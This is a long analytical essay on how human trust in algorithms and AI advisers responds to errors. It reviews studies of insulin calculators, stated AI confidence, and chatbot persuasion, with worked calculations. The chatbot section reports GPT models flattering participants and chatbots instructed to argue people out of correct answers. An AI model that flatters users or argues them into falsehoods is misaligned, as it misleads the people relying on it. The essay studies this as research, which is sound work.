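When people are told about an error of accuracy or detection, they usually judge a machine somewhat more harshly than a person who made the same error. The gap is moderate to large for jobs that humans normally do and small for jobs that algorithms normally do. Because the gap depends so much on what people regard as normal, it may shrink as machines take over more tasks. Losing confidence in a GPS after one bad route was a good example of the gap when the devices were new, but may be a worse one now that most drivers depend on them.

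The gap is much less consistent in experiments that measured trust or reliance before and after an error. Prahl and Van Swol found that people reduced their use of a machine's advice more than a person's, while Langer and colleagues found that trust fell more for the human. Han and Ko found no reliable difference, and neither did Leffrang and colleagues in their flood-forecasting experiment. These studies differed in the kind of error, the task and the starting level of trust, and the last two could easily have missed a moderate difference. A single figure for the gap would therefore be misleading, and the gap's direction is uncertain when the error suggests prejudice.

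None of these results shows that a harsher reaction to machines is a miscalculation. To show that, researchers would have to ask people how often they expected each source to be right, both before and after the same error. Renier and colleagues asked how often the decision maker made such mistakes, and the average answer was 31%. But they asked only after describing the error, so the answers can't show how much it changed anyone's estimate.

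## Insulin doses and other repeated choices

In the 2015 forecasting experiments, people chose between themselves and a model once. Someone who uses an algorithm for their job or health makes that choice repeatedly and sees how each decision turns out. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) point out in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* that most earlier studies were cross-sectional, meaning they observed people at only one point in time.

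People with type 1 diabetes make this kind of choice repeatedly, because they need insulin with every meal. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can make it dangerously low. The usual algorithm for choosing the dose is a bolus calculator, often built into an insulin pump. Suppose a patient needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and is about to eat 60 grams, which calls for 6 units. The calculator adds 2 units because the patient's blood sugar is high and subtracts 1 because a unit from an earlier dose is still active. It suggests 7 units, and the patient can accept this or enter another dose.

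Dietvorst and colleagues claimed that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in themselves after seeing both make mistakes. Wilson Lin, who studies information systems at Santa Clara University, tested this claim using 221,000 insulin dosing decisions. *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin's seminar abstract, reports the opposite pattern: patients reduced their use of the algorithm less after its mistakes than they increased it after their own mistakes.

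This gap is between reliance on the machine and reliance on the patient, and it favours the machine. It isn't an asymmetry ratio, because it doesn't include successes.

The abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size. Over many doses, even a modest difference could matter. Suppose use of the calculator falls by *f* points after each of its mistakes, rises by *g* points after each of the patient's, and doesn't change otherwise. The calculator can err only on doses where the patient follows it, and the patient only on the others. Use therefore settles where

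share followed / share overridden = (*g* / *f*) × (patient's error rate / calculator's error rate).

If *g* is twice *f* and both err equally often, the patient ends up following the calculator for two doses in three. A patient who reacted twice as strongly to the calculator's errors as to their own would still follow it half the time if they erred twice as often as it did. A patient who rarely uses the calculator makes most of the mistakes themselves, and those mistakes push them back towards it, a correction that a single binding choice doesn't allow.

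### What a bad reading reveals

A forecast's error is the difference between the predicted and actual values. The nearest equivalent for an insulin dose is a blood sugar reading outside the target range a few hours later, but the dose is only one possible cause. Exercise, illness, and the numbers the patient enters also affect the reading. If a patient who needs 1 unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate eats 90 grams but enters 60, the calculator suggests 3 units too few. A patient who suspects they miscounted has a good reason to keep trusting the calculator.

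A bad blood sugar reading can be more informative after a patient overrides the calculator than after they accept its dose, because a patient who accepts may have no dose of their own in mind to compare it with. Suppose the calculator suggests 7 units and the patient takes 5. If their blood sugar ends up too high, 7 units would probably have worked better, which is a reason to trust the calculator more and their own judgment less. If it ends up too low, 7 units would have been even worse, so the patient has no reason to follow the calculator more. Comparing patients' reactions in these two cases would show whether they learn from the calculator's suggestion or just switch after any bad result.

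Combining records from different patients can make it look as if they react to bad readings when none of them do. Suppose one patient follows the calculator for 90% of doses and gets a bad reading after 20% of all doses. Another follows it for 30% and gets a bad reading after 40%. For each patient, bad readings are equally common whether or not they followed the calculator, and a bad reading never affects whether they follow it next time. Here are the combined records for 100 doses from each patient.

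| Dose taken | Reading | First patient's doses | Second patient's doses | Calculator followed next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator's | Good | 72 | 18 | 78% |
| Calculator's | Bad | 18 | 12 | 66% |
| Patient's own | Good | 8 | 42 | 40% |
| Patient's own | Bad | 2 | 28 | 34% |

Use of the calculator appears to drop by 12 points after it makes a mistake, but only because the second patient accounts for more of the bad readings. It even appears to drop after the patients' own mistakes. In this example, the distortion would hide the pattern Lin found rather than create it.

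Comparing each patient only with their own record removes this distortion but doesn't account for changes over time. During an illness, for example, a patient may get worse readings and also prefer to set their own doses.

Another kind of selection could create Lin's pattern. Patients who abandon a calculator after a few early failures contribute few decisions to the data, so most of the decisions come from patients who tolerate its errors.

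### One binding choice or many small ones

Lin followed the field study with a controlled laboratory experiment. The asymmetry favoured humans in one-shot decisions, as in 2015, but favoured algorithms in repeated decisions, as it had among the patients. The result for repeated decisions makes it unlikely that the field pattern depends entirely on medical stakes, years of living with a device or dissatisfied patients dropping out of the data.

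It is less clear why repetition matters. One possible reason is that repeated choices are reversible. A person who tries the algorithm once more risks only one bad decision, whereas in the 2015 admissions studies a single choice determined whether a person or the algorithm would make ten paid forecasts. But reversibility makes it less risky to give either source another chance, so it explains milder reactions in general better than it explains why people would be milder towards the algorithm than towards themselves.

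Regret could explain that difference. In a repeated task, people who override the algorithm and do badly may regret turning down its help, whereas participants in the 2015 practice rounds had not yet turned down any.

A third explanation involves no bias, because people who mostly follow an algorithm build up a longer record of its performance than of their own. In the Beta model, one failure lowers an expected success rate *p* by *p*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the weight of the evidence behind it. Suppose someone expects both sources to succeed 70% of the time and holds these opinions as firmly as people did in the first of the 2015 studies, so that *n* is about 9 for the algorithm and 20 for themselves. Suppose also that they follow the algorithm on four out of five decisions and learn only about the source they used.

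| Decisions so far | Fall after the algorithm's next mistake | Fall after their own next mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 15 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 300 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |

The table keeps both expected success rates at 70% to isolate the effect of experience. This person judges the algorithm more harshly than themselves at first, but the reverse is true after about 20 decisions, even though they use Bayes' rule throughout. If this explanation is right, someone who overrides most of the algorithm's suggestions should continue to judge the algorithm more harshly, which an explanation based on regret does not obviously predict.

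Comparing one-shot with repeated choices can't by itself separate these explanations. An experimenter could show everyone the same results and vary only whether the next choice is binding, which would isolate reversibility. To test the effect of experience, they could randomly assign how often people had to follow the algorithm before they could choose freely.

Lin concludes that performance feedback does not fundamentally drive algorithm aversion and may increase the use of algorithms in repeated interactions. The first claim seems too strong, since feedback still worked against the algorithm in the one-shot decisions. Some real decisions are close to one-shot, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy a system after a trial.

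The result may also not extend to a choice between an algorithm and another person. The forecasting experiments by Prahl and Van Swol and by Leffrang and colleagues both involved repeated choices of that kind, but only the experiment by Leffrang and colleagues fits Lin's pattern.

### Discouragement or selection

A 2026 experiment seems at first to show a strong reaction to errors in a repeated task. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information people receive), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid showed 377 US residents photographs of 160 faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then labelled the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time, while participants were right 62% of the time before the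 advice and 66% after it.

Participants never learned anyone's true age, so they couldn't know when the AI had erred. The researchers instead identified advice that a participant probably saw as an obvious mistake. Advice counted if it contradicted an answer the participant was at least 90% sure of, the participant then moved by no more than 5 percentage points, and they had revised at least one earlier answer. This happened in 3,122 rounds, about 5% of the total. The drop mentioned earlier, from 22.0% to 10.7% of answers revised, was measured on the next face. Average movement towards the advice on that face was also about half as large, at 3.6 points compared with 7.1.

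Much of this drop follows from the definition, which counts a round only if the participant largely ignored the advice. People who usually ignore advice therefore account for a large share of these rounds. Contrary advice sometimes changed confident people's estimates. When participants put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%.

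This selection effect can be strong. Suppose half of the participants revise 5% of their answers and the other half revise 45%. When the AI contradicts a firm belief, the first group dismisses the advice 90% of the time and the second group 20% of the time. The first group then accounts for 82% of the dismissals. On the round after a dismissal, people revise about 12% of the time, compared with an average of 25%, even though no participant's tendency to revise has changed.

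Kovach and colleagues therefore compared each participant with their own average and controlled for the round, the participant's current belief and the AI's current advice. The drop in the chance of a revision then nearly disappeared (p = 0.184). The drop in movement towards the advice shrank to 0.7 points but was less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

A small reaction may thus remain, about a tenth of the average movement of 7.0 points. The evidence for it is weak, because only one of the three measures tested passed the usual threshold and the analysis was not preregistered. Comparing people with their own averages also doesn't remove the effect of spells of inattention. Someone who stops engaging with the advice for a few minutes may dismiss it on one face and ignore it on the next.

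A very small reaction could be the correct one. At the end, participants guessed on average that the AI had been right 68% of the time. If someone with that estimate is 95% sure that a face is over 21 and the AI says the opposite, they should think there is about a 90% chance that the AI is wrong. Their estimate of its accuracy should then fall from 68% to about 67.3%, if it carries the weight of 80 observed answers. Such a small change would hardly affect how they treat the next piece of advice, so the lack of a clear reaction doesn't show that people are too forgiving.

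### Users who leave and users who stay

*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from AI tools that help people find and summarise scientific papers. First-time users had a 10% chance of returning if they encountered an error, and a 53% chance if their first experience was successful.

Selection could also explain part of this gap, because casual visitors who never planned to return may type odd requests that make the tool fail. For selection to explain the whole gap, committed users would have to make up 53% of one group and only 10% of the other, even if they always returned and casual visitors never did. That would be an extreme difference, so at least part of the gap is probably a reaction to the error.

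As with the untested aid, a strong reaction to a first failure would not necessarily be a mistake. The errors in this comparison were also catastrophic failures, which are easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer. Every first-time user in the logs had either a good or a bad start, so there is no way to know how many would have returned without either experience. The 43-point gap therefore can't be divided into a fall after errors and a rise after successes, which would be needed to calculate an asymmetry ratio.

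Experimenters can avoid selection by deciding how many errors each person sees. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, participants predicted whether an AI tool would succeed in generating diagrams, then bid for a chance to use it to earn money. The average bid was $0.27 in the group that saw one error, $0.24 in the group that saw three and $0.21 in the group that saw five. Four additional errors lowered the average bid by 22%. The results did not support the hypothesis that errors on easy tasks would do more damage. Since everyone in these groups saw at least one error, the bids don't measure the effect of the first one, which is the one that matters in the research-tool logs.

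People can also reject an algorithm's advice without seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied drivers on a large Asian platform that introduced recommendations about where to go next. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own past experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing.

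This could be a reasonable response, because the algorithm was designed to improve the whole system and its advice might not have been best for the individual driver. It could also preserve a mistaken opinion through the hot stove effect, if drivers never go back to an area that was quiet last month.

Some people keep using a tool after an error because they never expected it to be reliable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), even consequential errors did not significantly change use among people who felt AI had expanded what they could do. One participant said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Under the odds rule, someone with such low expectations should react little to another error. They may also be right to keep using the tool if its successes are valuable and its mistakes are easy to correct. But a participant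 who used chatbots for translation in her legal practice said their wrong answers were hard to tell from correct ones. Also, a study of people who use AI will include few who gave it up after an error.

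## AI systems that state how confident they are

Many AI systems show a percentage, or a label such as "high confidence", with each answer. If the stated confidence is accurate, answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Users can then see which answers need checking. They should also learn more from an error at 95% than from one at 55%, because errors should be rare at 95% but make up nearly half of the answers at 55%.

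### Why a confident error reveals more

Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that a system's stated confidence is accurate, and a 20% chance that it is meaningless and the system is right half the time whatever it displays. When the system states 95% confidence, it will be wrong 5% of the time if its confidence is accurate and 50% of the time if it is meaningless. A wrong answer therefore divides the odds that the confidence is accurate by 10, and the user's belief falls from 80% to 29%. At 55% confidence, the error rates are nearly equal (45% and 50%), so a wrong answer lowers the belief only to 78%.

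| Stated confidence | Belief after a right answer | Belief after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 29% |
| 55% | 81% | 78% |
| 20% | 62% | 86% |

The odds rule still holds when an AI system states its confidence. At a stated confidence of 95%, the user expects a right answer 86% of the time, so trust should fall about 6 times as much after an error as it rises after a right answer. At 55%, the fall and the rise should be nearly equal.

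In the last row, the system displays 20% and gives a right answer. This lowers the belief that its percentages are accurate, because answers displayed with 20% confidence should usually be wrong. Trust in such a system therefore combines a belief about how often it is right with a belief about whether its percentages are accurate, and a single success can raise the first while lowering the second.

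### Five confident mistakes in a betting game

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, is an early study of how people react when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. Participants saw 60 invented trivia and maths questions that lacked key information, so nobody could know the answers. The simulated AI's stated confidence was their only clue to whether it was right. They judged each of its answers right or wrong, staked up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the result.

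The AI was normally right 70% of the time. It stated 45% to 85% confidence in its right answers and 20% to 55% in its wrong ones. After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and another saw five right answers given with 10% to 40% confidence. Both groups then got 45 more normal questions.

The confident mistakes lowered people's bets by about 1.4 cents. Afterwards, that group earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for a control group that saw only normal answers. The unconfident right answers affected bets less, but the group that saw them earned only 4.2 cents per question. Both kinds of answers probably made most participants lose money several times in a row, so some of their caution may be a reaction to those losses.

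The stronger reaction to confident mistakes could arise without a negativity bias. Someone who takes the percentages at face value would give each confident mistake a 15% chance on average, and each unconfident right answer a 25% chance. A run of five confident mistakes is then about 13 times less likely than a run of five unconfident right answers, so it should be more surprising.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes. The next table covers the questions after the run.

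| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 / last 20 questions | Correct judgments, up to question 40 / last 20 questions | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ / 6.8¢ | 92% / 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ / 6.4¢ | 87% / 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ / 5.9¢ | 84% / 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ / 5.3¢ | 86% / 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ / 5.5¢ | 80% / 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ / 5.8¢ | 72% / 84% | 2.9¢ |

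A single confident mistake lowered bets by an estimated half a cent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). That group had only 27 people, so a modest effect is still possible. But the study provides evidence about runs of errors and doesn't show that one bad answer undoes trust.

After five mistakes, people's judgments had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not. Smaller bets account for about two thirds of the lost earnings, if people were equally accurate on large and small bets.

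Some caution was reasonable at first, because by the end of the run a participant had typically seen five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence and only two or three right ones. But participants kept seeing normal right answers, and after about nine more questions a simple count would again favour trusting confident answers. By the last question, such an answer would have about a 74% chance of being right, based on that count. Since a correct judgment won as much as a wrong one lost, a person who wanted to maximise their average earnings should then have bet the full 10 cents. Participants may just have disliked risk, though, as even the control group bet only about 7 cents.

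The damage also spread to other kinds of questions. When the confident mistakes were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found a similar spillover when the AI didn't state its confidence. People who finished one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate expected about 3 points more accuracy at the start of the next, unrelated task. Some spillover is sensible if people think one system produces all the answers, but it can make them reject good answers in a field where the system is reliable.

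### An AI whose percentages people have to reinterpret

In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, published in March 2026, 200 people had to work out what an AI's confidence percentages meant. On each of 50 trials, they watched coloured dots move for one second. The AI then gave its answer for which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right, earned a cent if they judged correctly and saw the result. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge the answer.

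The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four AIs. Each AI was right half the time, and someone who knew how to interpret its stated confidence could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time.

| AI | Typical confidence when right / wrong | Correct judgments, first ten trials / last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | 62% / 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | 55% / 87% |
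| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | 62% / 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 42% / 69% |

People learned to discount an overconfident AI about as well as they learned to read a standard one. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. The reversed AI was much harder to learn to read. Even in the last 20 trials, 44% of the participants who worked with it correctly judged no more than 60% of its answers, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Many of them seem to have stopped using its confidence percentages instead of reading them backwards.

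Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to these judgments. It describes how a person turns the AI's confidence into an expected chance that the answer is right:

log odds of a right answer = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds of the stated confidence.

Baseline trust is how far the person trusts the AI regardless of the percentage, and sensitivity is how much the percentage matters to them. People began with some trust, expecting an answer at 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. After each result, their baseline trust changes by

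learning rate × (outcome − expected chance of a right answer),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As before, the learning rate is how strongly a person responds to the gap between outcome and expectation. The model allows one rate after right answers and another after wrong ones.

Equal rates already produce the asymmetry that the odds rule gives, so a bias against errors would show up as a higher rate after wrong answers than after right ones. The next table shows the changes for someone who expects a right answer 80% of the time.

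| AI | Learning rate, right / wrong | Change in baseline trust, right / wrong | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, for comparison | 0.30 / 0.30 | +0.06 / −0.24 | 4.0 |
| Overconfident | 0.29 / 0.46 | +0.06 / −0.37 | 6.3 |
| Underconfident | 0.51 / 0.14 | +0.10 / −0.11 | 1.1 |

With the overconfident AI, people responded more strongly to errors than to right answers, consistent with a negativity bias. With the underconfident AI, they responded more strongly to right answers. For the standard and reversed AIs, responses to errors and right answers were closer in strength.

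A fixed negativity bias can't explain the reversal. People were assigned to the AIs at random, so if they always gave bad news extra weight, the rate after errors should have been higher for every AI. Something else may have outweighed a fixed bias in the underconfident group. But the overconfident and underconfident AIs were mirror images, so such a bias should still have made the lean towards errors in the overconfident group larger than the lean towards successes in the underconfident group. Instead, the rate after errors was 1.6 times the rate after successes in the overconfident group, while the rate after successes was 3.6 times the rate after errors in the underconfident group.

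The answers given at 50% confidence may explain why the order changed. The overconfident AI almost always got these answers wrong, and the underconfident AI almost always got them right. People who expected these answers to be right 65% of the time therefore had to learn from the overconfident AI's errors and the underconfident AI's successes. This fits the preference for informative feedback that Li and Steyvers propose.

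Their claim that the overconfident group lost trust quickly after confident mistakes is less accurate. That group's AI typically gave its wrong answers with 50% confidence, and gave only about one in seventy of them with 80% or more. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people react to a wrong answer given with 95% confidence.

The estimated learning rates also depend on the choice of model. Trust had to fall a long way in one group and rise a long way in the other, and a model with separate rates for errors and successes can fit a fast fall with a higher rate after errors. In the card-gambling study described earlier, an apparent bias disappeared under a different model of learning. The same model with equal rates, or with rates that decline over time, might fit these data nearly as well. Asking people directly how often they expected the AI to be right would be a better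 test.

### Stated confidence and rated trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) gives less support to the idea that an AI's stated confidence changes the effect of an error. Participants answered 30 questions with the help of a simulated AI that stated its confidence. Some answered school science questions, while others were doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. After learning whether each answer was right, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

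The researchers then tried to predict these ratings from the AI's record. One method kept a running average in which each right answer counted as +1 and each wrong answer as −1. Another multiplied these values by the AI's stated confidence, so that a confident mistake lowered predicted trust more than a hesitant one. On 30 sessions set aside for testing, the correlation between predictions and people's ratings was 0.434 for the first method and 0.430 for the second.

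The second method should have done better if people had punished confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones. But this was a weak test, because the method gave a mistake at 95% confidence only 1.7 times the weight of one at 55%. In the likelihood calculation above, a mistake at 95% changes the log odds about 22 times as much as one at 55%. The method also gave right answers the same extra weight as wrong ones. A fairer test would estimate the weight of each outcome from the ratings.

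An AI's stated confidence also affects whether people accept a wrong answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was accurate (high for right advice or low for wrong advice), but by only 2 points when it was misleading. People were more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice when the label was "high".

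Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that a confident mistake can mislead people, whether or not they later trust the AI less because of it. They can learn from the mistake only if they discover it, and they may not discover it without feedback, as Jones and colleagues found with chatbots that argue their case.

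### Whether distrust helps people catch errors

When an AI doesn't state its confidence, users can still try to be sceptical of everything. Peters and Scharlau tested this in the image-classification study mentioned earlier, in which trust fell during a stretch of poor advice and did not recover, although reported use of the advice did. Participants either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They classified 216 images alone, then did so again at least a day later with simulated AI advice. The advice was about 90% accurate for the first 72 images, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks of 24, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

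Participants rated their trust, their distrust and their use of the advice five times. Neither trust nor distrust clearly changed after the first drop in accuracy, to 75%. Distrust had risen by the end of the period of lower accuracy, and neither trust nor distrust returned to its earlier level.

The slow reaction is understandable because few participants would have noticed the AI's accuracy fall from 90% to 75%. The procedure describes feedback only for practice rounds, so in the main task they probably had to judge the advice by whether it matched their own opinion. Their performance without the AI corresponds to about 68% accuracy. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would disagree with it on about 8.5 of every 24 images when it was 90% accurate and 9.8 when it was 75% accurate, a difference of about one image. At 45% accuracy, they would disagree on about 12.4.

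The lasting loss of trust is not necessarily a mistake either. The AI's cumulative accuracy was 90% before the bad stretch, 75% at the end of it and 80% at the end of the session. Someone who based their trust on the whole record should therefore have finished with less trust than they started with, but should also have kept using the advice, since 80% was still better than they could do alone. On this reading, it was reasonable for trust ratings to stay lower while use of the advice recovered.

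To test whether distrust helps, Peters and Scharlau told about half the participants to be cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others read that the AI might make some errors but was generally good, and that they should use its advice.

| | Told to be cautious | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Accepted right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
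| Switched to wrong advice after first deciding otherwise | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Switched to right advice after first deciding otherwise | 74.4% | 74.1% |

The warning made almost no difference to these choices. On the study's more sensitive measure of performance, it may have slightly reduced the harm from wrong advice, but that difference could be chance. It also slightly reduced the benefit from right advice, and this effect was clearer. Overall, participants who received the warning did no better than the others. The warning may have been too weak to test distrust properly, since participants read it only before the task began, and it didn't clearly raise their reported distrust.

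People's reported distrust was more closely related to their choices. Those who distrusted the AI more lost less from its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.32) but also gained less from its right advice (−0.26). People who are good at a task may notice more errors and so become more distrustful. In that case, their skill rather than their distrust would protect them from wrong advice.

The doctors in the study by Srinivasan and Thomason showed a similar trade-off. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. But they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. In both studies, distrust seems to have made people less willing to follow advice in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Accurate statements of confidence can help people tell them apart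 by directing their doubt to the answers most likely to be wrong.

In Paderborn University's *AI study shows*, Peters relates the findings to chatbots' disclaimers, shown before use, that answers may be wrong. Like the warning in the experiment, these disclaimers apply equally to every answer. Peters and Scharlau describe other evidence as mixed. In one earlier experiment, a disclaimer before the conversation didn't change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers, but in another, a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout made people rely less on wrong answers.

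## Chatbot advisers that are right, wrong or mixed

A chatbot can argue for its answer and reply to objections, which might make up for a bad record. In November 2026, Jones and colleagues published four experiments on how much an adviser's record matters in such conversations.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (the answer is forwards). They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was always a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for whichever answer they assigned it.

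In the first four conversations, the chatbot's assigned answers were all right, half right or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. The chatbot agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed. The main measure of reliance was the share of participants who then adopted its answer.

These three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The developer-forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025) quotes the company's notice. The fourth experiment used GPT-5, which OpenAI will shut down on 11 December 2026. The change of model may matter because GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. Early flattery was associated with successful persuasion, but the experiments didn't test whether it caused the persuasion.

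### Persuasion in the fifth conversation

The 123 undergraduates in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%.

Experiment 3, with 420 participants, made persuasion harder. Each participant's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the chatbot had to talk them out of a right answer. The researchers also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and dropped the chatbot with a mixed record.

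| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Persuaded after four right answers | After two right and two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, confidently right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, confidently right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The chatbot's record made a large difference with feedback, but no detectable difference without it. The 10-point difference in the last row is in the opposite direction from the one expected and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

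Half the people in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25% adopted the hint after four right hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but there was no clear sign that the assistant's record mattered less when people saw only hints. People may therefore learn how far to rely on a chatbot much as they learn to use any other clue, without needing to build a relationship with it.

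### Whether trust is only lost

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. The calculation in the next table tests this using their published rates. People without feedback are the baseline, because they had the same conversations but didn't learn who was right.

| Fifth question | Effect of four visible successes | Effect of four visible errors | Fall divided by rise |
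|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiments 1 and 2) | 90% to 95%, +5 points | 89% to 61%, −28 points | About 5 |
| Confidently right (Experiment 3) | 38% to 67%, +29 points | 48% to 21%, −27 points | 0.9 |

Among unsure people, errors mattered about five times as much as successes. Among confident people, the two mattered about equally.

A ceiling may explain the difference, since a rate of 90% can rise by only 10 points. Experiment 3 gives a way to estimate how much a ceiling would explain. Without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 44% of the people in its two conversation groups. Compared with that, four successes multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 2.6, and four errors divided them by about 3.0. If the same factors had applied in Experiment 1, starting from the 89% in Experiment 2, the chatbot would have persuaded 95% of people after four successes and 73% after four errors. The actual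 figures were 95% and 61%.

The ceiling is therefore enough to explain the small gain. The fall was 12 points larger than this calculation predicts, but the 61% comes from only 36 people and has a margin of error of about 16 points. The gain is also based on few people, as about 2 of 40 resisted the chatbot with a perfect record in Experiment 1, compared with 5 of 49 in Experiment 2.

Another weakness of the table's first row is that Experiments 1 and 2 ran at different times. Random assignment in Experiment 1 establishes that the two records differed in effect by 34 points, but how those points divide into a gain and a loss depends entirely on the baseline from Experiment 2. If that baseline had been 78% instead of 89%, the gain and the loss would have been equal. The asymmetry could therefore have arisen because the students in Experiment 2 were 11 points easier to persuade than the participants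 in Experiment 1. The first conversation, before anyone had feedback, shows no sign of this, as the average of the rates for true and false answers was 71% in both experiments. But only about half the participants disagreed with the chatbot in that conversation, so a difference of 11 points could have gone undetected.

A ceiling explains the results for confidence less well. Jones and colleagues also measured how far people's confidence moved towards the chatbot's answer, on a scale where a complete reversal counts as 100 points. Among unsure people, four successes increased this movement by 2 points (from 46 to 48) and four errors reduced it by 26 (from 45 to 19). Without feedback, their confidence could have moved about 15 points further than it did, so successes had room for a larger effect. Among confident people, successes increased the movement by 26 points (from 35 to 61) and errors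 reduced it by 18 (from 42 to 24). A general tendency to give errors more weight should have appeared in both groups.

Measuring changes within a session avoids the need to compare experiments. In Experiment 1, the persuasion rate of the chatbot that was always right rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth, while that of the chatbot that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35%. With feedback in Experiment 3, the first rate rose from 74% to 90% and the second fell from 61% to 42%. The fall was 1.4 times the rise in Experiment 1 and 1.2 times the rise in Experiment 3. These figures are noisy, but they don't suggest that people only lose trust.

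The conclusion that people lose trust rather than gain it therefore holds best when a chatbot persuades nearly everyone from the start. When people already had firm opinions, a chatbot's good record raised their reliance on it about as much as a bad record lowered it.

These results don't show whether people reacted too strongly to errors, because nobody asked them beforehand how often they expected the chatbot to be right. The 61% figure suggests that some reacted too weakly, since by the end participants in that group rated the frequency of the chatbot's errors at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Following it could still have been sensible if its arguments had helped them see the right answer, but across all of Experiment 1, participants were right on 51% of the fifth questions before the conversation and 47% after it.

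### Errors that nobody confirms

People without feedback often resisted a bad chatbot's errors but relied on it just as much later, so their continued trust can't be explained simply by a failure to notice errors. During the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the chatbot disagreed with people, it persuaded 83% of them if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. In Experiment 3, the figures were 81% and 48%.

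Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. That caution was reasonable on these questions, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Suppose someone expects the chatbot to be right 80% of the time and knows that their own confident answers are right only 55% of the time. If they disagree with the chatbot, there is still a 77% chance that it is right, so the disagreement is only weak evidence of an error. For someone whose confident answers are right 95% of the time, the chance is only 17%, so that person can detect most of the chatbot's errors without being told.

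On subjects people know well, a bad adviser would disagree with them more often than a good one. The design also removed this clue, which people often have. Each chatbot responded to four of a participant's confident answers, two correct and two wrong. The chatbot that was always right agreed with the correct answers and disagreed with the wrong ones, and the chatbot that was always wrong did the reverse. Without feedback, both records looked the same, with two agreements and two disagreements.

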